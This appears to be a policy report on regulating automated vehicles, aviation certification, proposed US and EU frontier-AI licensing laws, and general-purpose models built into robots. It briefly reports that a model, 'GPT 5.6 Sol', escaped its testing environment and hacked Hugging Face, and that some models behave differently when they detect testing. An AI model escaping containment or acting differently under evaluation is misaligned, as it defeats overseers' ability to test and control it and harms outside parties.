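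In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), the responsible minister says the government will use a statement of safety principles to decide which vehicles to authorise, monitor them afterwards and choose sanctions. The standard is again a careful and competent human driver. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The consultation closed in September, and the government plans to put the final text to Parliament in 2027.

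Some services can start before the full system is in force. Applications for a pilot scheme opened in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Until the full system takes effect, the UK government allows passenger permits for vehicles listed under a 2018 law. The pilots should show whether the human-driver standard is usable before officials have to refuse anyone under it.

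From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a vehicle to British customers as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it. They also commit an offence if they create the same impression in other words. Makers of health chatbots can avoid device law by saying little about medical use, but a carmaker gains nothing by staying silent about self-driving, because the driver remains responsible.

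### What recalls of driving software achieve

The American system depends on finding faults after cars are on the road. Four recalls, as reported by the companies to NHTSA, give an idea of how quickly that works:

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | After hitting a pedestrian, a car could pull over and drag her | About five weeks after the crash |
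| Tesla, December 2023 | About 2 million | Driver assistance did too little to keep drivers attentive | More than two years after NHTSA began investigating |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | The software wrongly predicted how a towed truck would move | 9 to 32 days after the crashes |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars could drive past stopped school buses | About a month after NHTSA began investigating |

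In the first Waymo case, a robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars ran the same software, so they made the same mistake, which two human drivers would be unlikely to do so close together. The shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo began updating its fleet nine days later and finished within about a month, before it filed the recall.

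The school bus recall is less reassuring. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by mid-November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped buses. In April 2024 NHTSA also opened a new investigation into whether the remedy in Tesla's recall had worked. Neither company needed a regulator's approval before sending out its fix. A software recall can reach every car within days, but nobody outside the company has to test first whether the new version is better.

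The Cruise case concerned the company's conduct as well as the safety of its cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

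A software update could correct the car's decision to pull over, but it could not give regulators a reason to believe the company's next report. California took the cars off the road before Cruise filed its recall, and it could do so because the company needed a permit that the state could suspend. This is good evidence for regulating the company as well as the product, though it comes from one unusually clear case.

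These four recalls show that regulators depend heavily on what companies report, though they are not a fair sample of all driving software and cannot show how many faults remain undiscovered. NHTSA is seeking to reinstate its crash-reporting requirements in a lighter form that focuses on safety-critical information. Fewer trivial reports would help its investigators, but the lighter requirements could also leave out early warnings that look trivial. In Europe, the Commission has tested signs of danger that appear before a crash. On records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drivers in those records were human, so someone still has to check whether the measure works for driving software. The Commission also wants manufacturers to have an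 emergency recovery plan for faults that hit a whole fleet at once, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

### How aviation divides the work

European aviation law approves the designer, the design and the factory. For a large airliner, it works like this:

1. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the company a design organisation approval. The company must have competent staff, engineers who check compliance independently of those who did the design, and a system for auditing itself.
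2. EASA certifies the aircraft type after examining the analyses, ground tests and flight tests that show it meets the safety requirements.
3. The manufacturer gets a separate production approval, which covers its ability to build aircraft that match the certified design.

An approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself. EASA decides how closely to examine other changes based on how new and critical the feature is and on the company's past performance. A change to a cabin shelf may need no EASA involvement, while a new flight control function should get a lot. Because a poor record leads to more product checks, the company has a commercial reason to keep its own checks honest.

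Engines have their own type certificates. The engine maker has to show, for example, that the casing will contain a broken fan blade. It also states the limits and assumptions under which the engine is safe, such as temperatures, loads and the aircraft's fuel supply. The aircraft maker must then show that its installation stays within those limits and that the aircraft can withstand the vibration after a blade breaks. It does not have to repeat the blade test.

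Both companies remain responsible after delivery. Each must investigate failures of its own product and report a possible unsafe condition to the authority within 72 hours of identifying it. The authority can then order every airline to inspect or repair the part. If rules like these covered the warehouse robot's planner, the frontier developer would have to report faults to a regulator and state the conditions in which its model was reliable, which would be one difficulty in applying such rules. The robot's maker would have to use the model only in those conditions.

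### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved companies do much of the certification work on its behalf. Selected employees of the manufacturer act for the FAA while the manufacturer still pays them. Boeing had this arrangement when it developed the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified as a modification of a design first approved in 1967. The long series of comparisons with older models made it easier to overlook what was new, as with medical devices approved through a chain of comparisons with earlier devices.

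The new part was a flight control function called MCAS. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing extended the function to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far, but left it dependent on one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

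An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Information about the function had reached different groups in fragments. The US House of Representatives' transport committee, which finished its inquiry in 2020, also found a conflict of interest in the FAA's delegation of authority to Boeing employees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

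The committee also found that Boeing wanted to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because this could have led to more certification work and pilot training. That matters for any system where the regulator concentrates on what is new, including EASA's, because the company knows the design best and has the strongest reason to call a change minor.

MCAS was conventional software with rules written by engineers, and a reviewer who read them could have seen that one bad sensor reading was enough to trigger it. Delegation failed because the people who understood the function did not fully inform the regulator about it. With a neural network, the company may not know which inputs will cause an error, so even honest disclosure would be incomplete.

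Defenders of delegation correctly point out that aviation authorities could never employ enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and that commercial flying became extremely safe under this system. These points support delegating routine checks, but not letting the manufacturer decide which parts are routine. In December 2020, after the Boeing 737 MAX had been grounded for about 20 months, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

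### Machine learning in European aviation

EASA has moved cautiously on learned components. Its guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and more independent automation, but so far covers only the first two in detail. The guidance sets out "learning assurance", in which the developer defines the conditions of use, shows that the training data cover them, checks how well the trained model handles new data, and confirms that it behaves the same on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service.

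In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this guidance into formal specifications, with later rules to apply them to particular areas of aviation. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the EU's July 2026 amendments also add a paragraph to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation. When the Commission writes detailed rules under those articles for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

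This duty is weaker than the Commission's duty for machinery, because in aviation there is no deadline and "taken into account" leaves more room to depart from the Act. The difference is defensible for an airliner, which already gets far more outside scrutiny than a packing machine. It would be harder to defend for a small drone with a learned landing system, which gets much lighter supervision.

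### What depends on knowing the use

A regulator could apply many of the company checks to the developer of a general-purpose model. An auditor can examine whether testers are free to report bad results, who has authority to stop a release and how the developer investigates incidents, without knowing what every customer will do with the model. Inspectors can read confidential analyses on the developer's premises, as they do with driving systems. A regulator can also hold a named company responsible for an update and limit the number of users until there is enough evidence to allow more.

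The judgement that a product is safe enough is much harder to transfer to a general-purpose model. A driving system has a defined set of roads, a human driver to compare it with, and usually the option of stopping. A model that both drafts contracts and plans robots' routes can't be fairly compared with any single careful and competent human, and its error rate on contracts is of little use in judging the risk to packers who work in the same aisle as the robots.

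Component certification has the same problem. An engine maker can give the aircraft maker limits for thrust, temperature and vibration, and both can measure them. A model developer could state which version it supplies, how long it will remain available and what kinds of error it has found. It could not give a limit for how often the planner would send a robot into a crowded aisle, because that depends on the instructions, the warehouse and the rest of the robot. A certificate for the model would therefore save the robot's maker much less testing than an engine certificate saves an aircraft maker.

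## How licensing of frontier developers would work

A licensing law could require an inspection of a frontier developer's security, testing and incident handling before the developer trains or releases a model. No AI law in force in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a general-purpose model. Of the main bills before the US Congress in December 2026, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would clearly require permission, and it would license the release of each model, not the company.

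### The parts of a licence

Suppose the developer of the robot planner's model wants to train a successor. A licensing law first has to define which projects need permission. Most drafters use training compute (C), the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations, the usual threshold in American texts. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would take more than nine months to train it.

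Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so it suits a rule that applies before training. It is a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. Tests based on revenue or spending identify companies that can afford to comply, but a company with rich investors can train a dangerous model before it has any customers. Measured capability, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, is closest to what the regulator cares about. But nobody can measure it before the model exists, so this test works better for release than for training.

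The law also has to state what the permission covers:

| Permission for | Evidence the regulator could ask for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Security, staff, safety procedures, past incidents | Shows little about any particular model |
| A training run | Training plans, results from smaller models, points at which the developer will stop and test | Nobody can be sure what the finished model will do |
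| A release | Tests of the finished model and a safety case | Too late for theft or accidents before release |

The evidence has to be checked by the developer, a private assessor or government testers. The developer knows the model best but wants to sell it. A private assessor paid by the developer has the same conflict of interest as a notified body. Government testers avoid that conflict and may know more about weapons, but they have to compete with developers for staff.

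A licence would probably carry conditions. The regulator might ban live internet access during training, or limit the first release to a few thousand users. If the developer broke a condition or someone discovered a new danger, the regulator could suspend the licence, hold a hearing and decide whether to restore it. Suspension works for a model on the developer's own servers because the developer can switch the model off.

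A developer that needs a licence must wait for the regulator's approval, whereas one subject to a veto may proceed unless the regulator objects. American drug law uses both. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An understaffed regulator lets dangerous models through under a veto and delays safe ones under a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint that has neither. Under the blueprint, government evaluators would have to test each model before release, but they couldn't block it, and the developer could release the model if the evaluators missed a deadline.

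### From the 2023 proposals to export controls

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made an early detailed case for regulating frontier AI. They argued that ordinary regulation might fail because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. They also warned that licensing could reduce competition.

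That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license developers. Their outline made the licence conditional on risk management, testing before release and incident reporting, which went beyond the registration requirement described in *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end*, a news report from the time. The plan covered both advanced general-purpose models and models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, so it combined the licensing of developers with control of particular applications.

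Congress did not adopt licensing. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In 2024, five senators introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, 2024), but it failed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The US government has since begun to restrict models without a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. But the Commerce Department applied export controls ten days later, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing regime. The Office of Rep. Lieu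 reports that Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked which legal powers the administration meant to use and which officials would make the decisions (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). These are fair questions about any licence, because a developer needs to know what it must show and how to appeal, and the public needs to know whether an official refused permission because of a danger or for political reasons. The episode weakens the argument that without a licensing law developers could release what they like, since officials may restrict models anyway under laws written for other purposes.

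### What the laws in force require

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American figure. The European Commission can also designate models below that level. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

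The developer does not have to wait for an answer before it trains or releases the model, so the model goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

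New York and Illinois have passed laws related to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. If a large developer's tests showed that its model could help someone build a weapon, California could penalise the developer for hiding the result or for breaking its own safety framework. But the developer writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

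### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
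|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in the same period | Hire a licensed private verifier |

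*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

Under the July bill's registration requirement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a licence, the statement needs nobody's approval, and it contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for not having a current statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

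The bill requires licences only for the verifiers. The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and the verifier judges whether that framework and the developer's other safeguards are good enough. The verifier must report at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended corrections, but the bill doesn't itself require the developer to adopt them.

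A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, which gives it a good reason to be strict. But the verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so victims would have even less recourse than the patients who sued TÜV Rheinland over breast implants.

Verifiers would accept a developer's safeguards if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who accepted optimistic forecasts of economic growth could therefore approve even a very dangerous model. Medicines regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but the patient who takes the risk of a medicine usually gets the benefit. A model's benefits go to its developer and users, while people who never use it share the risk of an engineered pathogen.

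The Secretary of Commerce would have the strongest power, which is to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This broadly means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding by the Secretary. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

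This emergency veto would be the only lawful way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use an export law for that purpose, though they might argue that an ordinary export restriction had a different purpose.

The emergency power would apply as soon as the bill became law. The safety frameworks, audits and registration would follow a year later. Once the government licensed the first verifier that could take on the work, very large developers would have a year to hire one, so independent verification could easily take 18 months to begin.

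### State laws and the revised bill

The first version of the bill would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should instead pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The July bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, for example by setting rules for warehouses with robots.

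*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version goes further and no longer overrides stronger state laws. The bill has lost its formal Republican co-leader for now, although Trahan says talks with Obernolte continue.

### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only bipartisan bill of the current ones, because Maloy is a Republican. The three had announced an outline on 19 November in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

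Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
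| Before release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce can block it |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI draft covers more of what happens before a release. Evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally, and the government could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities or require it to keep humans overseeing its research. These powers could control more of a developer's work than a licence for each release would. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer can release several generations of models in that time. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately.

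None of the bills seems to have been written with machines or devices in mind. The July FRONTIER text doesn't mention physical products, components or sector regulators such as the FDA. Hashim and colleagues don't mention any provisions on these in the three current texts either, though their comparison is short.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published another plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Unlike a release licence, the plan would give the government power to block risky training.

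Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so its support is some evidence that a frontier developer could operate under them, but weaker evidence that they would be strict enough. A month earlier, Politico had published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder to prevent dangerous releases than it is now.

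### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding which companies to regulate based on features of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research. The rules would cover the company's security, internal use of models and safety decisions as a whole. Bank supervision works in a similar way, since supervisors examine a bank's capital and management without approving every loan.

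Company-based regulation avoids arguments about whether a model's training compute is just above or below 10^26 operations. It also covers dangers that come from combining models or from running one for longer on a hard problem, which adds nothing to training compute. It needn't involve a licence, but it could, as it does for banks.

The July FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A company must have trained a large model and also meet the financial tests. A company that had spent $20 billion on AI but had no revenue would therefore not count even as "large". It would have to publish a report with each release, report incidents and obey emergency orders, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or a verifier. If the purpose is to find companies able to build dangerous models, spending alone would be a better test.

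### Approval modelled on medicines

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA's methods to propose closer oversight of general-purpose models. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before it can sell it. It tests the drug on a few people, then on larger groups, and submits the results. The FDA approves the drug for a stated condition, keeps monitoring it and can withdraw approval.

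An AI regulator could require developers to release models in stages. A developer might first give a model to a hundred vetted testers, then to 10,000 customers, and release it widely only after the regulator had reviewed the results of each stage. This would reveal some problems while few people were exposed to them, and the regulator wouldn't have to rely on a single decision.

Tests of a frontier model before approval would show less than drug trials do. A drug trial estimates how often side effects occur in patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test in the same way. The worst harms would also come from people looking for a weakness. If 3,000 attempts to get weapons advice from a model all fail, the success rate for attempts like those is probably below one in 1,000. That result is much weaker evidence about an attacker who tries something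 the testers didn't think of. Approval testing would therefore be better at finding common failures than at ruling out a catastrophe.

### Why ask for permission in advance

Product duties begin at sale, which advocates of licensing consider too late for some of the most serious risks. According to Lieu's office, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model was still in testing, so a licence required only for release would also have come too late. The case supports rules on how companies contain models during training and testing, which regulators could enforce through company licences.

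The same model can also go into thousands of products. If it gives dangerous chemical advice, it makes more sense for a regulator to have the developer fix the fault than to ask every business that uses the model to add a filter. This argument works best for faults that are dangerous almost everywhere the model is used, and most of the robot planner's faults are not of that kind.

Fines and lawsuits can deter many kinds of carelessness without requiring developers to get permission first, and the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If an accident could cost $1 trillion and the company is worth $100 billion, liability exposes it to at most a tenth of the loss. For harms of that size, regulators have to rely more on prevention.

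### Objections and replies

**Licensing could protect the companies that already have licences.** A three-month wait harms an established developer much less than a new one with nothing else to sell. Large companies can also hire former regulators and help write the standards. The news site Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

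Defenders reply that thresholds spare small companies, an argument the Office of Rep. Obernolte makes for the July FRONTIER Act's spending test. A threshold helps a start-up that builds on someone else's model, but not a serious challenger, which has to cross it to compete. Strict deadlines for the regulator, published criteria and a ban on incumbents judging applications would help more, though licensing would probably still reduce competition somewhat.

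**The tests are too weak to justify granting or refusing a licence.** Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't easily show that it lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A licence based on such tests could give false assurance.

While tests remain weak, the first licences should depend on things that inspectors can check, such as whether an intruder can copy the model's parameters and whether staff can stop a training run. Developers should not be left to rely on their own tests. The regulator could then allow developers to release models in stages, and tighten the conditions as tests improve. Without enough staff to do this, it would either leave applicants waiting or approve them without proper checks.

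**Compute thresholds become outdated.** If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years, a quarter of the American threshold. Developers can also stay under the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. But as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more ordinary models.

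The usual solution is to let the regulator update the compute threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, but the July FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs. They could exempt harmless models but couldn't add a dangerous one that needed less compute. A better law would let the regulator raise or lower the threshold and designate individual models below it that tests had shown to be dangerous.

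**Licensing gives regulators limited control over open-weight models.** Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the model after the regulator withdraws permission. A developer in another country may never have needed permission. An emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act would cover altered versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted with them.

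This is an argument for checking domestic developers' models before release, because there is no later chance. The July bill already treats publishing a model's parameters as a substantial modification that requires a new report. A licence could also require the developer to strip out the model's safeguards, as a hostile user would, and then test it.

Refusing to license open releases would hurt researchers, who use open-weight models to study how AI works, and robot makers, who may want a local copy so that no supplier can change a robot's planner. A regulator should therefore have to show what danger an open release would add to that of the models people can already download. Refusing a domestic model achieves little if a foreign one is equally capable. Licensing is most useful for models that are clearly more capable than every public one, and only while they remain so.

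## What both regimes miss when a general-purpose model is built into a product

A regulator of frontier developers examines a model without knowing which machines it will end up in, and machinery authorities know little about the models inside the machines they examine. Usually only the manufacturer can test the two together, and it may have to do so without access to the model itself. This limitation matters a great deal when a general-purpose model controls a machine's movements or talks to a child, but little when the model is a small detector that the manufacturer trained.

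### Four ways to build the robot

Suppose the warehouse robot's only learned component is a person detector that its maker trained. No AI authority supervises the network as a model, because it performs only one task. The national machinery authority can inspect the robot, and a notified body has to assess the detector if frozen networks count as self-evolving. There is no gap between the two regimes in this case. The maker has the images, the parameters and the test results, and its main difficulty is proving that any network is reliable enough.

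The maker could instead download an open-weight vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into the robot's movements. A well-known example is OpenVLA, which academic researchers released in 2024. It has about 7 billion parameters and builds on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The maker would fine-tune such a model on recordings of its own robot at work, and could then run as many tests as it liked and keep the same version for ten years. But it couldn't see everything the original model learned from, because Meta published Llama 2's parameters but not its training data. The publisher of an open-weight model may also never find out that its model is in a half-tonne machine.

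A robot maker may instead buy the planner as a remote service. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and different companies may be responsible for them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises how the frontier developer handles the model's systemic risks, such as help with weapons, while the machinery authority supervises the robot. Neither has a particular duty to examine how the model plans routes around people on foot. The robot maker can examine this only by sending the model instructions and looking at the plans it returns.

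Finally, a frontier developer could build the whole robot and run it on its own model. It would have the training data, the braking distances and the accident reports, so it would lack none of the information that the other manufacturers are missing. Its supervision is still divided, as this summary of the position in the EU shows:

| Learned component | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the robot | Who can examine the combination |
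|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained by the manufacturer | Nobody separately | National machinery authority | The manufacturer, and a notified body if the law requires one |
| Controller adapted from an open-weight model | The AI Office, if the original model counts as general-purpose | National machinery authority | The manufacturer, without the full training records |
| Planner bought as a remote service | The AI Office | National machinery authority | The manufacturer, through the supplier's interface |
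| Frontier developer's own robot and model | The AI Office | National machinery authority | The developer |

A notified body might also have to assess the controller or either planner if it performs a safety function and counts as self-evolving. A machinery authority can test any of these robots after an accident. It would learn what the robot does but would often struggle to learn why, or whether other companies' machines have the same fault.

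### Why compute thresholds miss most embedded models

Robots have to correct their movements several times a second, so their makers prefer models small enough to run on board. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a computer that a robot can carry. Meta trained the Llama 2 model of this size on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was

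6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations.

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, which is 119 times as much. The usual American threshold of 10^26 is about 1,190 times as much.

| Training | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on warehouse recordings | 7 billion | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^19 | About 240,000 times below |
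| Training the original model | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 119 times below |
| The same model with more data | 7 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 16 times below |
| A frontier model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10 times above |

Small models now often train on much more data than Llama 2 did, but a 7-billion-parameter model would still need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold.

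The model in this example may not count as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the indicative test is whether a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Llama 2's smallest version took slightly less compute than that, and a version trained to output movements may also fail the second part. The Commission says the test isn't absolute, so a regulator could still decide that a smaller model is general-purpose.

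Fine-tuning doesn't normally make the robot's maker a model provider either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning in the table uses 0.05% of that compute.

Legislators chose the thresholds to find models that might help someone cause a catastrophe, so none of this shows that the thresholds are too high. A robot's danger to the packers depends mostly on its weight, its speed and what it does near people. CERRE (2025) questions whether training compute is a sufficient or even a necessary measure of a model's risk. That doubt is justified for embedded models, but lowering the thresholds would be a poor remedy. It would bring in many small models used for translation or office work, and the regulator still wouldn't know which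 of them were controlling machines.

### Who is in charge when the developer builds the product

Article 75(1) of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. The idea is that the authority supervising a model should also supervise what its developer builds with it. But the European Commission's official consolidated text, *Article 75*, lists exceptions, including one for systems "related to products" under the product laws in Annex I. These products include toys, medical devices, cars and machinery.

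If a frontier developer sells a chatbot on its website, the AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot. If the developer puts the same chatbot in a doll, the AI Office still supervises the model, but the national authority for toys supervises the doll. The developer can't avoid supervision of the model by selling it only inside its own products, because under the Act's recitals a model counts as on the market when its developer sells a system that contains it.

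The European Union's legislators say national authorities should stay responsible "where there is specific sectoral supervision". This is sensible because a machinery inspector knows about braking distances and emergency stops, and the AI Office would have to hire people who do. Two authorities with full powers over the same robot could also give its maker contradictory orders.

The weakness is in how the two authorities exchange information. Under Article 75, a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. This would help an inspector investigating a learned brake on a child's ride-on car, but not one investigating the warehouse robot, because Article 75 is not among the few provisions of the Act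 that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. The machinery inspector could still ask the Office for information, but would have no right to receive it.

The legislators have come closer to joining the two kinds of supervision for some software. Under the European Commission's text, if a frontier developer's own high-risk system falls within the AI Office's remit and needs an outside assessment, the Office is responsible for the assessment and has a notified body carry it out. In practice, this mostly applies to biometric systems such as face recognition. A developer that builds a face-recognition service on its own model could have one authority responsible for the model, the service and the assessment before sale. No single authority has all these responsibilities when a developer builds a robot, even though a robot can physically injure people.

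### What a supplier has to tell the manufacturer

Divided supervision would matter less if manufacturers could get good information from their suppliers. Three provisions of the AI Act deal with this. The two in Article 25 apply to AI in products from August 2028, and the one in Article 53 already applies.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it has to provide | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
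| Article 25(2) | A company whose AI system someone else turns into a high-risk system | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing | A company that clearly ruled out such a change |
| Article 25(4) | A supplier of a model, tool or service used in a high-risk system | The information, access and help that a written agreement specifies | Suppliers of free open-source tools, but not of general-purpose models |
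| Article 53(1)(b) | The provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation for companies that want to build on it | Providers of open-weight models without systemic risk |

The first of these duties is the most useful to a manufacturer and the easiest for a supplier to avoid. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a supplier doesn't have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms of use would probably be enough. This is partly fair, because a company shouldn't have to prepare safety documentation for a use it has forbidden. But the supplier doesn't have to check whether its customers obey, and it can keep collecting their fees if they don't.

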